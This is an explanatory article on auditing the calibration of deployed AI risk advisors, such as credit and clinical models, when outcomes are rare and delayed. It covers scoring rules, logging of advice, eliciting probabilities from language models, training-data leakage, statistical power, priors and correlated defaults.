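# Auditing the calibration of deployed AI advisors when outcomes are rare and delayed

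## What calibration is and why rare, late outcomes make it hard to check

An AI advisor is a deployed AI system whose stated or implied probabilities people use to make decisions, such as whether a bank should lend or a hospital should discharge a patient. The advisor is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so about one in ten of the cases it puts at 10% should end in the event. An auditor checks this by comparing the advice with the outcomes, which is fairly easy for forecasts of tomorrow's rain but a hard statistical problem when the events are rare and happen years later. Many of the methods for dealing with this problem come from weather forecasting and medical statistics.

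Suppose an advisor estimates that each of 10,000 borrowers has a 0.1% risk of defaulting within the year. That implies 10 expected defaults, but 16 occur. The advisor may be miscalibrated, with the true risk nearer 0.16%, or the true risk may have been 0.1% and the extra defaults due to chance. How far chance alone can move a count that small depends on the sample size and can be calculated, but an auditor first has to know exactly what is being tested.

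### Calibration and discrimination

The advisor in this example gives everybody the same number, 0.1%. If that is the base rate, meaning how often the event happens across all cases, the advisor is calibrated but nearly useless. The lender can set aside the right reserve for the whole portfolio but learns nothing about which borrower to refuse. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) plots forecasts by their miscalibration and their discrimination, and the best constant forecast has zero of both.

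Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but surgeons who followed the new numbers would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

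QRISK2 and NICE Framingham both estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) report that the two models had almost equal AUROCs on 2 million British patients, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, but that Framingham overestimated the risk. If treatment started at an estimated risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many, despite its marginally better discrimination. Yet studies of machine learning in medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery.

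Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasts, point out that a forecaster can always correct reliability (their word for calibration) statistically after the fact, but cannot improve resolution, which is close to discrimination, in this way. The correction has to be learned from outcomes, though, and few are available when events are rare and late.

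### Scoring a set of forecasts

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event, so lower is better. Take four loans, one of which defaults:

| Loan | Outcome | Advisor | Squared error | Base rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid (0) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
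| 2 | repaid (0) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | repaid (0) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | default (1) | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Brier score | | | **0.055** | | **0.1875** |

Both columns of probabilities add up to one expected default, and one loan defaulted. The advisor scores better because it gave the highest probability to the loan that defaulted. A constant forecast of the base rate *p* always scores *p*(1 − *p*). Forecasters often report the proportional improvement on that baseline, called the Brier skill score, as in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026). The advisor's skill score is 1 − 0.055/0.1875, or about 0.71.

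When Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950, he wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", according to Waghmare and Ziegel in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecaster states its true belief. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scores language models on forecasts of real events, the true probability earns an expected score of 0.24 and a rival forecast earns 0.4. By the formula, the rival forecast is off by 40 percentage points.

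Improper scores are especially misleading when events are rare. Average absolute error, a variation on Brier's score, gives a better result to an advisor that denies a small risk altogether. If an event has a true probability of 0.1%, an advisor that states 0.1% has an expected error of about 0.002, while one that states zero has an expected error of 0.001. Plain accuracy is no better, since an advisor that always answered "no default" would have been right about 99.84% of the 10,000 borrowers.

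The Brier score avoids this problem but barely changes when small probabilities are wrong. For the 10,000 borrowers, it is 0.0015978. If the advisor had stated the actual frequency, 0.16%, it would have been 0.0015974. Weather forecasters have devised special scores for extremes partly for this reason. The other common proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. In a contest of solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues analyze, the Korean Space Weather Agency received an infinite logarithmic score but beat a Trinity College Dublin forecast on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193. The economist Reinhard Selten thought such a harsh penalty was unacceptable. It is easier to defend in an audit of rare disasters, where the most serious error is to call a disaster impossible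 when it then happens.

### Four levels of calibration

A single score does not show where the probabilities go wrong. For that, Van Calster and colleagues set out four increasingly strict levels of calibration in 2019. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that each level implies the weaker ones.

At the lowest level of calibration, the advisor's stated probabilities are right on average. The observed-to-expected ratio measures this by dividing the number of events that happened by the sum of the stated probabilities. A ratio above 1 means the advisor understated the risk on average. The ratio for the 10,000 borrowers is 1.6. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumors, the ratio was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29). The model's AUROC in the same women was 0.91, so it ranked them by risk very well, even though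 the risks it stated were too low.

Next comes the right spread. An advisor can be right on average and still exaggerate, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration slope captures this by fitting a line to the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

true log-odds = *a* + *b* × stated log-odds

The slope *b* should be 1, and a value below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, a stated 90% means 75% and a stated 10% means 25%. A stated 0.1% means about 3%, which is thirty times as much, so overconfidence can cause the largest proportional errors at the low probabilities used in advice on rare events. A model for coronary artery disease had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. A common cause of low slopes is overfitting, in which a model fits random noise in its training data. ADNEX had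 a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its probabilities was about right.

The third level of calibration requires events to occur at the stated frequency for each stated probability. Analysts check this with a reliability diagram, which plots observed event frequency against stated probability. A calibrated advisor's points lie along the diagonal, and points above it mean the advisor understated the risk. To draw the diagram, analysts usually sort the cases by stated probability, divide them into five or ten groups, and plot each group's event frequency against its average forecast. The diagram can change with the choice of groups. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) removes this instability by fitting a curve that never decreases and using the data to determine the groups. Reliability diagrams reveal errors that averages miss. One model in *Broad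 external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* was accurate up to a stated risk of about 17%, but a stated risk of 30% corresponded to an observed frequency of about 20%. This error did not affect most patients, because about 92% were in the accurate range. When events are rare, each group may contain too few of them to estimate a frequency reliably. If 10,000 cases with an average risk of 0.1% are divided into ten equal groups, each group has one event on average.

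Strong calibration, the last level, requires predictions to match the frequency of events in every subgroup, down to every combination of characteristics that the model uses. Suppose half of the 10,000 borrowers are salaried with a true risk of 0.04%, and half are self-employed with a true risk of 0.16%. A model that predicts 0.1% for everyone is right overall and at the only probability it states, but its prediction is too high for every salaried borrower and too low for every self-employed one. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopic. Auditors can still test a few subgroups that matter, and *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* does this by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance. Each split leaves fewer events in each subgroup.

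### Four obstacles

The number of events limits what an audit can detect far more than the number of cases does. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. At an event rate of 0.1% a year, observing 200 events takes 200,000 borrower-years. If a test finds no significant miscalibration in a handful of events, that is very weak evidence of good calibration, but Van Calster and colleagues warn in the 2024 overview that people use such results to claim a model is well calibrated.

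Delay also makes calibration hard to check. An auditor can't test a piece of advice until its outcome is known, which for a ten-year cardiovascular risk can take up to a decade. Conditions change during that time. European fertility clinics, for instance, now transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them, which may change the calibration of models that predict whether treatment will succeed. By the time the outcomes are in, the auditor may be assessing an old version of the advisor on a population that has since changed.

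Outcomes also tend to arrive together. A recession or the closure of a large employer pushes many borrowers into default at once. Suppose the 10,000 borrowers fall into 1,000 groups of ten, and each group has a 0.1% chance of defaulting together and otherwise has no defaults. Every borrower's risk is still exactly 0.1%, and the expected number of defaults is still 10. But about 37% of years have no defaults, another 37% have ten, and the remaining 26% have twenty or more. If borrowers defaulted independently, years with no defaults or with twenty or more would be very rare, so in about 63% of years an auditor who assumed independence would conclude that a perfectly calibrated advisor was badly calibrated.

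Finally, the advice can change the outcome. If a doctor acts on a warning and prevents a death that the advisor correctly rated as likely, the warning looks exaggerated. The opposite case is harder to notice. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that predictions can be harmfully self-fulfilling, so a model that is still calibrated after deployment may be useless for decisions.

### How an advisor expresses a probability

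Checking calibration requires a probability to test. A scoring model such as ADNEX or a bank's default model gives one directly for each case. An ensemble forecast, the standard method in weather prediction, runs a simulation many times from slightly different starting points and uses the share of runs in which the event happens as its probability. With fifty runs, that share can only be a multiple of 2%, so estimating a risk of 0.1% requires further statistical processing.

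*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four measures of a language model's confidence: the probability the model assigns internally to the words of its answer, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, a percentage stated in the text, and hedging words such as "likely". Earlier studies disagreed about which measure is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) suggests this is because the ranking can change with the measurement method, even for the same answers. This work mostly concerns confidence that an answer is correct. It also applies to risk when the question is whether an event will happen, since 99.9% confidence in "no" implies a risk of 0.1%. Estimating so small a risk from repeated runs would take thousands of runs.

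Words are the most common form and the hardest to audit. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions. The models ranked them as people do, but "possible" averaged about 51%, against 37% in human studies, and most models also set "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people do. A reader may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a smaller risk than the model assigns to it. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the reverse step, from numbers to words. They gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choice for the same input, but the order of the phrases did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. The lowest likelihood in that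 experiment was 5%, fifty times the risk in the loan example. An auditor can't tell whether an advisor's "exceptionally unlikely" means 1% or 0.1%, and the observed-to-expected ratio would be ten times as high on the second reading.

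## Recording the advice and fixing the test in advance

An auditor who checks a three-year forecast can use only what somebody wrote down when the advisor made it. Each piece of advice therefore needs a log entry, completed before anyone knows the outcome. Here is one for a loan:

| Item | Example entry | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Payments at least 90 days overdue | The bank has 16 borrowers who are 90 days overdue and 7 who are bankrupt, and the auditor can't tell which number to compare with the 10 expected defaults |
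| Horizon | Within 12 months of December 1, 2026 | A default in month 14 could count for or against the advisor |
| Stated probability | 0.6% | An entry that says only "approve" could stand for 0.6% or 0.01% |
| Model version | Full version identifier and settings | The auditor blames the current version for a retired version's errors |
| Prompt and inputs | Full prompt, and the borrower's file as it stood that day | Nobody can repeat the advice, because the bank has since updated the file |
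| Decision | Lent at the standard rate | The auditor can't tell a safe borrower from a risky one whom the bank made safe by demanding a guarantor |
| Settlement rule | The bank's payment ledger on January 31, 2028; early repayment counts as no default | Two auditors classify the same restructured loan differently |

Prediction markets need several of these items to pay out bets. The prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), which tests language models on market questions, could serve as a template. It contains the event, the closing time, an excerpt from the settlement rule and a list of possible outcomes, and the model must give probabilities for exactly those outcomes.

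It is easy to forget to specify the period a forecast covers. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a review of surgeons' forecasts, describes two studies in which researchers asked for a patient's risk of death without giving a time frame, then checked the answers at several time points. A surgeon who meant an 8% risk within a year will seem to overestimate the risk if the researchers count deaths at 30 days. An analyst who can choose the time frame after seeing the deaths can also choose the one that makes the forecasts look most accurate.

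The auditor also needs the horizon to know which cases are ready to score. A default settles a forecast as soon as it happens, but "no default" is certain only at the deadline. Suppose an advisor correctly gives a 10% risk to 500 one-year loans and 500 three-year loans. After a year, 50 of the one-year loans and about 17 of the three-year loans have defaulted. An auditor who scores every loan with a known outcome finds 67 defaults among 517 loans, or 13%, so the advisor wrongly appears to understate the risk. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the effect with 100,000 simulated events and a forecaster that always gives the true probability. The auditor can avoid this bias by leaving out all the three-year loans, including the 17 defaults, until their three years are up.

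The log must also include the cases where nothing went wrong. If a bank kept records only for its 16 defaulters, each with a stated risk of 0.1%, an auditor couldn't tell whether 16 was too many. That depends on how many other borrowers had the same stated risk and repaid. Incident reports can't fill this gap. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held in 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency, where one participant complained that current monitoring efforts focus on incidents, which depend on news coverage. Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened also favors those who always predict disaster.

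The log should also include unusable answers. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) put 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket to six language models. On the more recent half of the questions, most of the models gave about 1,500 usable probabilities, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave only 1,152. If a model fails to give usable answers more often on hard cases, leaving out those failures makes it look better than it is. A complete log will often contain personal data, which makes it harder to decide who should hold it.

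### Getting a probability from a language model

If a language model would otherwise say only that "default is unlikely", it is best to have the model state a probability as part of its advice, so that the user sees it too. If an auditor asks for one later, the audit tests a probability that nobody acted on.

The simplest method is to ask for a probability in the prompt, but the model may report a different probability from the one requested. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models 300 yes-or-no questions about future events and requested their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number of at least 50 on all but one question. If those numbers were its confidence in "yes", it should have answered "yes" nearly every time and been right about 40% of the time, since 40% of the events happened. It was right 65% of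 the time, so it must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in that answer. Nel ranked GPT-5.2 the worst calibrated of the five, but much of its apparent error may come from this mismatch.

Models also tend to give round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100% and was mostly a multiple of 5. A model that works in steps of 5 can't state a risk between zero and 5%. Asking for the expected number of defaults among 100,000 similar borrowers may help. The log should keep every digit, because a probability of 0.001 becomes zero when rounded to two decimal places, and the logarithmic score is then infinite if the borrower defaults.

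Another method is to ask the same question many times. If the answers are "yes" or "no", the share of "yes" answers measures how often the model changes its answer, which may be very different from the risk. A model that puts the risk of default at 1% could reasonably answer "no" every time. Even for ordinary probabilities, repeated sampling isn't always better than asking the model to state a probability. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), where models estimate probabilities for their own next actions, sampling beat stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini but only matched them for GPT-5.4-nano, and it cost more. For rare events, it makes more sense to ask for a probability several times and average the answers. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with three runs per question in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026). The log should keep each run as well as the average, since the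 user may have seen only one run.

If the advisor states probabilities only in words, the auditor has to assign ranges to the phrases before seeing the outcomes. Suppose "exceptionally unlikely" means below 1%. Then 10,000 loans with that label could produce anything from zero to about 100 defaults without contradicting the advisor, so the test is much weaker than one based on numerical probabilities.

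Models don't always use the phrases consistently, either. Petridis and colleagues gave each of their 19 models a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 percentage points on average, which is good for everyday use but too coarse to separate 1% from 0.1%. Llama 3 8B missed by 27.7 points, more than the 25 it would have missed by if it had always answered 50. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that how well models chose phrases varied between settings such as floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations, so a single table of ranges may not suit all advice. Since users act on their own reading of a phrase, the fairest ranges are the ones the advisor prints next to it.

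### How well calibrated the stated probabilities are

In Nel's experiment, the models badly understated low probabilities. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events probabilities below 10%, averaging 5.4%. About two of them would be expected to happen, but seven did. Qwen3-235B did worse. It gave 73 events an average probability of 3.9%, and 26 happened, compared with about three expected. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports more favorable results. On 1,367 events, all the selected models were better calibrated than the market baseline. Neither experiment is strong evidence about risks below 1%, which would take far more cases to test.

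In medicine the error can go the other way. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 18 facts about each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain and asked for the probability of death in hospital. One of their four prompts included examples of earlier patients, all of whom had died. The published error rates imply that with this prompt ChatGPT gave about 300 patients a risk of 50% or more, which amounts to at least 150 expected deaths, but 86 patients died. When the researchers also told ChatGPT to reason step by step, it gave only about 190 patients a risk of 50% or more. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.861 to 0.864, so the added instruction lowered the stated risks without improving the ranking much. An auditor without the prompts couldn't explain the difference. The researchers treated the numbers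 as relative scores and did no formal calibration analysis. They used the ChatGPT website, which didn't show the exact model version, so nobody can be sure of repeating the test on the same model.

Other clinical results are mixed. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 which emergency patients would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its Brier score was 0.219, compared with 0.042 for a model trained on hospital records and 0.25 for giving every patient a 50% chance. The more recent *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares a language model with intensive care specialists and describes the model's calibration as limited but acceptable, with a slight tendency to overestimate.

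The probabilities that models assign internally to their answers can also be poorly calibrated. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, used them as risk scores on 31 datasets from finance, medicine and other fields. On the median dataset, the average gap between probability and observed frequency was 24 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models ranked cases fairly well, with median AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71, but misjudged how common the outcome was, and their reliability curves often lay entirely above or below the diagonal. Recalibration can correct much of this error if there are outcomes to learn from. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, raw probabilities for patients with sepsis, stomach cancer or leukemia clustered near 0 and 1, but after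 recalibration the Brier scores were comparable to those of the best conventional models.

These experiments compare each probability with a single outcome, so the true risk in any one case remains unknown. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using fictional cases generated from a simulation whose probabilities can be calculated. One memo describes a healthcare company in a shrinking economy with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, and the company's true risk of default within a year is 12.3%. In the main comparison, each model received 25 other memos with their outcomes before giving its estimate. Of 16 models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities on credit risk, while GPT-5.6 Terra was best at predicting whether a journal would accept a paper. A good score means that a model can learn risks from examples, but it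 is weaker evidence that the model knows how often real companies default.

### When the model changes before the outcomes arrive

Most of the models in these experiments already have successors, and a model that makes a three-year forecast today will probably go through several versions before the outcome is known. The auditor can freeze a copy of the old version, re-run old cases on the new one, or pool results across versions.

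A frozen copy gives the cleanest test, because the outcomes apply to exactly the model that gave the advice. A bank can easily keep a copy of its own scoring model or of a language model with downloadable weights, but the vendor of a hosted model may withdraw it. The bank also has to choose between giving up improvements for three years and testing a model it no longer uses. If it upgrades, it can still run the frozen copy and the new model on the same new borrowers and compare their probabilities without waiting for outcomes.

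Re-running old cases, which weather forecasters call hindcasting, tests the current version without waiting for new outcomes, but a new language model may have learned the old outcomes in training. Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether telling a model to ignore what it knows solves this problem, using 477 forecasting questions and nine models. The models still did better on events from before their training cutoffs, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap. On questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of the period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On events that neither could have known about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem, because nearly all of it complied with the instruction.

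How much later information distorts a test depends on the subject. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found that it explained almost none of a search-using model's performance on legal cases but nearly all of its apparent ability to rank stocks. Training data is unlikely to include an ordinary borrower's default but probably includes the recession that caused it.

Even partial knowledge of the outcome distorts the score, because a forecast that moves halfway toward the true outcome has only a quarter of the squared error. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that comparing scores before and after the training cutoff, a common way to check for such leakage, is unreliable because models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff. Four of five leading models failed a version of this check on questions whose answers they could not have seen.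 Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose training ended before any of the outcomes occurred.

Pooling versions provides the most outcomes, and when events are rare it may be the only way to get enough. But the versions' errors can cancel out. If one version's probabilities imply 5 defaults and 8 occur, and the next version's imply 5 and 2 occur, the pooled observed-to-expected ratio is 1. Li, Li and Cong found no significant difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on the same questions, and Opus 4.6's Brier score was only 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1's. But on geopolitics the two Opus versions scored 0.229 and 0.102, although much of that difference could be chance because there were only 34 questions. Pooling is reasonable if the versions give similar probabilities to the same cases, but the auditor should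 still publish the counts for each version.

### Choosing the size of error that matters

How similar the versions need to be, and how accurate, depends on what people do with the probabilities. Weather forecasters have a simple model of this called the cost–loss rule. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise follow the event. If the probability is *p*, the expected loss without the precaution is *pL*, so it pays to act when

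*p* > *C*/*L*

If the precaution prevents only part of the damage, *L* is that part.

A lender that can spend $1,000 on a guarantee to avoid a $100,000 loss benefits on average from buying it when the risk of that loss is above 1%. If the advisor states 0.6% when the true risk is 1.2%, the lender skips the guarantee and accepts an expected loss of $1,200 to save $1,000. If the advisor states 5% when the true risk is 10%, the lender buys the guarantee, as it would have done with the correct figure. The advisor states half the true risk in both cases, but only the smaller error in percentage points changes the decision. The expected Brier penalty added by the harmless error is about 70 times as large as that added by the harmful one.

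The auditor can use the same rule to set a tolerance, meaning the largest error that users can accept. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's cases each year have stated risks spread evenly between 0.5% and 1%, and the advisor understates all of them by the same factor:

| True risk ÷ stated risk | Stated risks that lead to the wrong decision | Cases a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8% to 1% | 800 | $100,000 |
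| 1.5 | 0.67% to 1% | 1,333 | $333,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% to 1% | 2,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the lender can accept losing $100,000 a year, the audit should be able to detect a ratio above 1.25 in this range. Overstated risks make the lender buy guarantees it doesn't need, so they need a separate limit, which may be more or less strict. The auditor should write down both limits before any outcomes arrive. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can argue for a different limit.

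An advisor with several kinds of users may need several tolerances. For the 10,000 borrowers with a stated risk of 0.1%, a true risk of 0.16% would not change any decisions at the 1% threshold. But a lender that used the same probabilities to set its reserves would put aside money for 10 defaults when it should expect 16.

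## How many outcomes an audit needs

Suppose an audit has to catch an advisor whose true risks are twice the ones it states. The simplest test compares the number of events that happened with the expected number, *E*. If the cases are independent and the risks small, the count for a calibrated advisor follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* events is

*P*(*k*) = *E*ᵏ*e*⁻ᴱ / *k*!

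The auditor sets a limit that the event count has at most a 5% chance of reaching if the advisor is calibrated. With 5 expected events, a calibrated advisor has a 6.8% chance of 9 or more events and a 3.2% chance of 10 or more, so the limit is 10. If the true risk is double the predicted risk, the count averages 10 and reaches the limit only about 54% of the time.

| Expected events | Limit | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubled risk |
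|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 20 | 29 | 3.4% | 97% |

The 10,000 borrowers had 10 expected defaults and 16 actual ones, which is exactly at the limit. Reaching it was partly luck, because if their true risk was 0.16%, the auditor had only a 53% chance of seeing 16 or more defaults.

The number of cases doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand loans at 1% and 100,000 loans at 0.01% both give 10 expected defaults and almost exactly the same test. What changes is how long the auditor has to wait. For a lender that makes 2,000 loans a year:

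| Stated risk | Loans for 5 expected defaults | Loans for 10 | Years of lending for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50 |

The auditor must then wait for the last loans to reach their deadline. These figures also assume a single test on a date fixed in advance, since testing the data repeatedly produces more false alarms.

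Smaller errors take much longer to find. The lender with 2,000 cases a year at stated risks between 0.5% and 1% expects about 15 defaults a year among those cases. To have a roughly 80% chance of catching the error, the audit needs about 10 expected defaults (eight months of lending) if the true risk is 2 times the stated risk, 30 (two years) if it is 1.5 times, and 110 (more than seven years) if it is 1.25 times. The lender's tolerance was 1.25 times, so its audit would take longer than most models stay in service.

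Overstated risks are harder to detect than understated ones. If an advisor's stated risks add up to 10 expected defaults, the auditor needs to see 4 or fewer to conclude that the risks are overstated. When the advisor states twice the true risk, that happens only 44% of the time.

The 5% level is a convention, and an auditor who worries more about missed faults than false alarms can relax it. With 5 expected events, lowering the limit from 10 to 9 raises the false alarm rate from 3.2% to 6.8% and the chance of catching a doubled risk from 54% to 67%.

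### Intervals for small counts

An interval gives users more information than a verdict, because it shows which errors are consistent with the data. The exact 95% interval for 16 defaults runs from 9.1 to 26.0. If the true average were 9.1, a count of 16 or more would happen 2.5% of the time, and if it were 26.0, a count of 16 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. Dividing by the 10 expected defaults gives an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.6, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.60. This interval includes 1 even though the test rejected calibration, because the test was one-sided at the 5% level and the interval allows 2.5% on each side.

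The 95% Poisson confidence interval for the expected number of events narrows slowly as more events are observed. With 5 events, it runs from 1.6 to 11.7, a sevenfold range, and with 100 it still runs from 81 to 122.

An auditor can also use an interval to put the burden of proof on the advisor. If the advisor's forecasts imply 10 defaults and 10 happen, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the expected number is 17. The auditor can then rule out a true risk twice the stated figure, but not one 1.5 times as high.

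When no events occur in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If each case has risk *p*, the chance of no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of a painkiller, used this rule to set its sample size at 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

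For an advisor that states a 0.1% default risk, 1,000 loans without a default put the upper bound on the true rate at 0.3%, three times the stated risk. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 loans without a default. Zero defaults can suggest that the advisor overstates the risk, but only if it predicted at least 3 defaults. If a calibrated advisor predicts 1, there is still a 37% chance that none occur.

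The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators want drug companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and that this can make those side effects look more common than they are. The rule works only if somebody would have noticed the events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked, and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a zero.

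### Adding prior evidence

A Bayesian analysis combines the count with what the auditor believed beforehand. A convenient prior for the ratio of true to stated risk is a gamma distribution centered on 1, with a strength *a* that works like earlier data: *a* events seen when *a* were expected. After the audit, the average estimate of the ratio is

(*a* + observed events) / (*a* + expected events)

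Two auditors with different priors would read the 16 defaults very differently:

| Prior | Average ratio | 95% interval | Chance that the ratio exceeds 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*a* = 1) | 1.55 | 0.90 to 2.36 | 78% |
| Strong (*a* = 20) | 1.20 | 0.84 to 1.62 | 38% |

The first auditor would probably conclude that the advisor is outside the lender's tolerance, and the second that it is probably within it. With ten times the data, 160 defaults against 100 expected, both would put the chance that it is outside at 99% or more. So the prior matters most when events are rare, and a vendor has an interest in a strong one. A prior with a strength of 20 is equivalent to claiming that the advisor has already passed a test with 20 events. The auditor should ask what evidence supports the prior and fix it before the outcomes arrive.

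Earlier data from elsewhere often provide less information than the number of patients suggests. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) built priors for testing a COVID-19 model in London from the results for 70,349 patients in eight other regions of Britain. Because the deterioration rate varied by region, the prior for that rate provided only as much information as about 281 patients from London would.

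### When cases share a cause

All the calculations so far treat the cases as independent. If borrowers work for the same employer or live through the same recession, each one adds less information. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same group, which lenders call default correlation. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

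Suppose the 10,000 borrowers work for 100 employers, with 100 borrowers each, and *ρ* is 0.01. If one borrower defaults, each colleague's risk is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2, so the test behaves roughly as if defaults came in pairs. An auditor who keeps the limit at 16 will raise a false alarm about 13% of the time. Raising the limit to 20 brings that rate back down, but it also cuts the chance of catching a doubled risk from 84% to 54%, the same chance as in an audit that expects 5 independent defaults.

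Correlation reduces the information more when a single cause affects every borrower. If *ρ* is only 0.001 but applies to every pair of borrowers, because they all depend on the same economy, the design effect for 10,000 borrowers is 11. That leaves the equivalent of about 900 independent borrowers and 0.9 expected defaults. Adding borrowers barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so a lender with a million borrowers would learn about as much from one year as a lender with 1,000 independent ones. To learn much more, the lender would need data from more years with different economic conditions.

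The auditor usually can't estimate *ρ* from a handful of events, so it's best to choose a plausible range in advance and report the result at both ends.

Forecasts can also overlap in time. A three-year forecast made in 2026 and another made in 2027 share two years, so a recession in 2028 could make both wrong. Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, shows why this is a problem for long forecasts in particular. If each outcome arrives before the next forecast, the errors of a forecaster who makes full use of past outcomes should show no pattern, and an auditor can test calibration with few further assumptions. When forecasts overlap, the auditor also has to assume something about how their errors are related.

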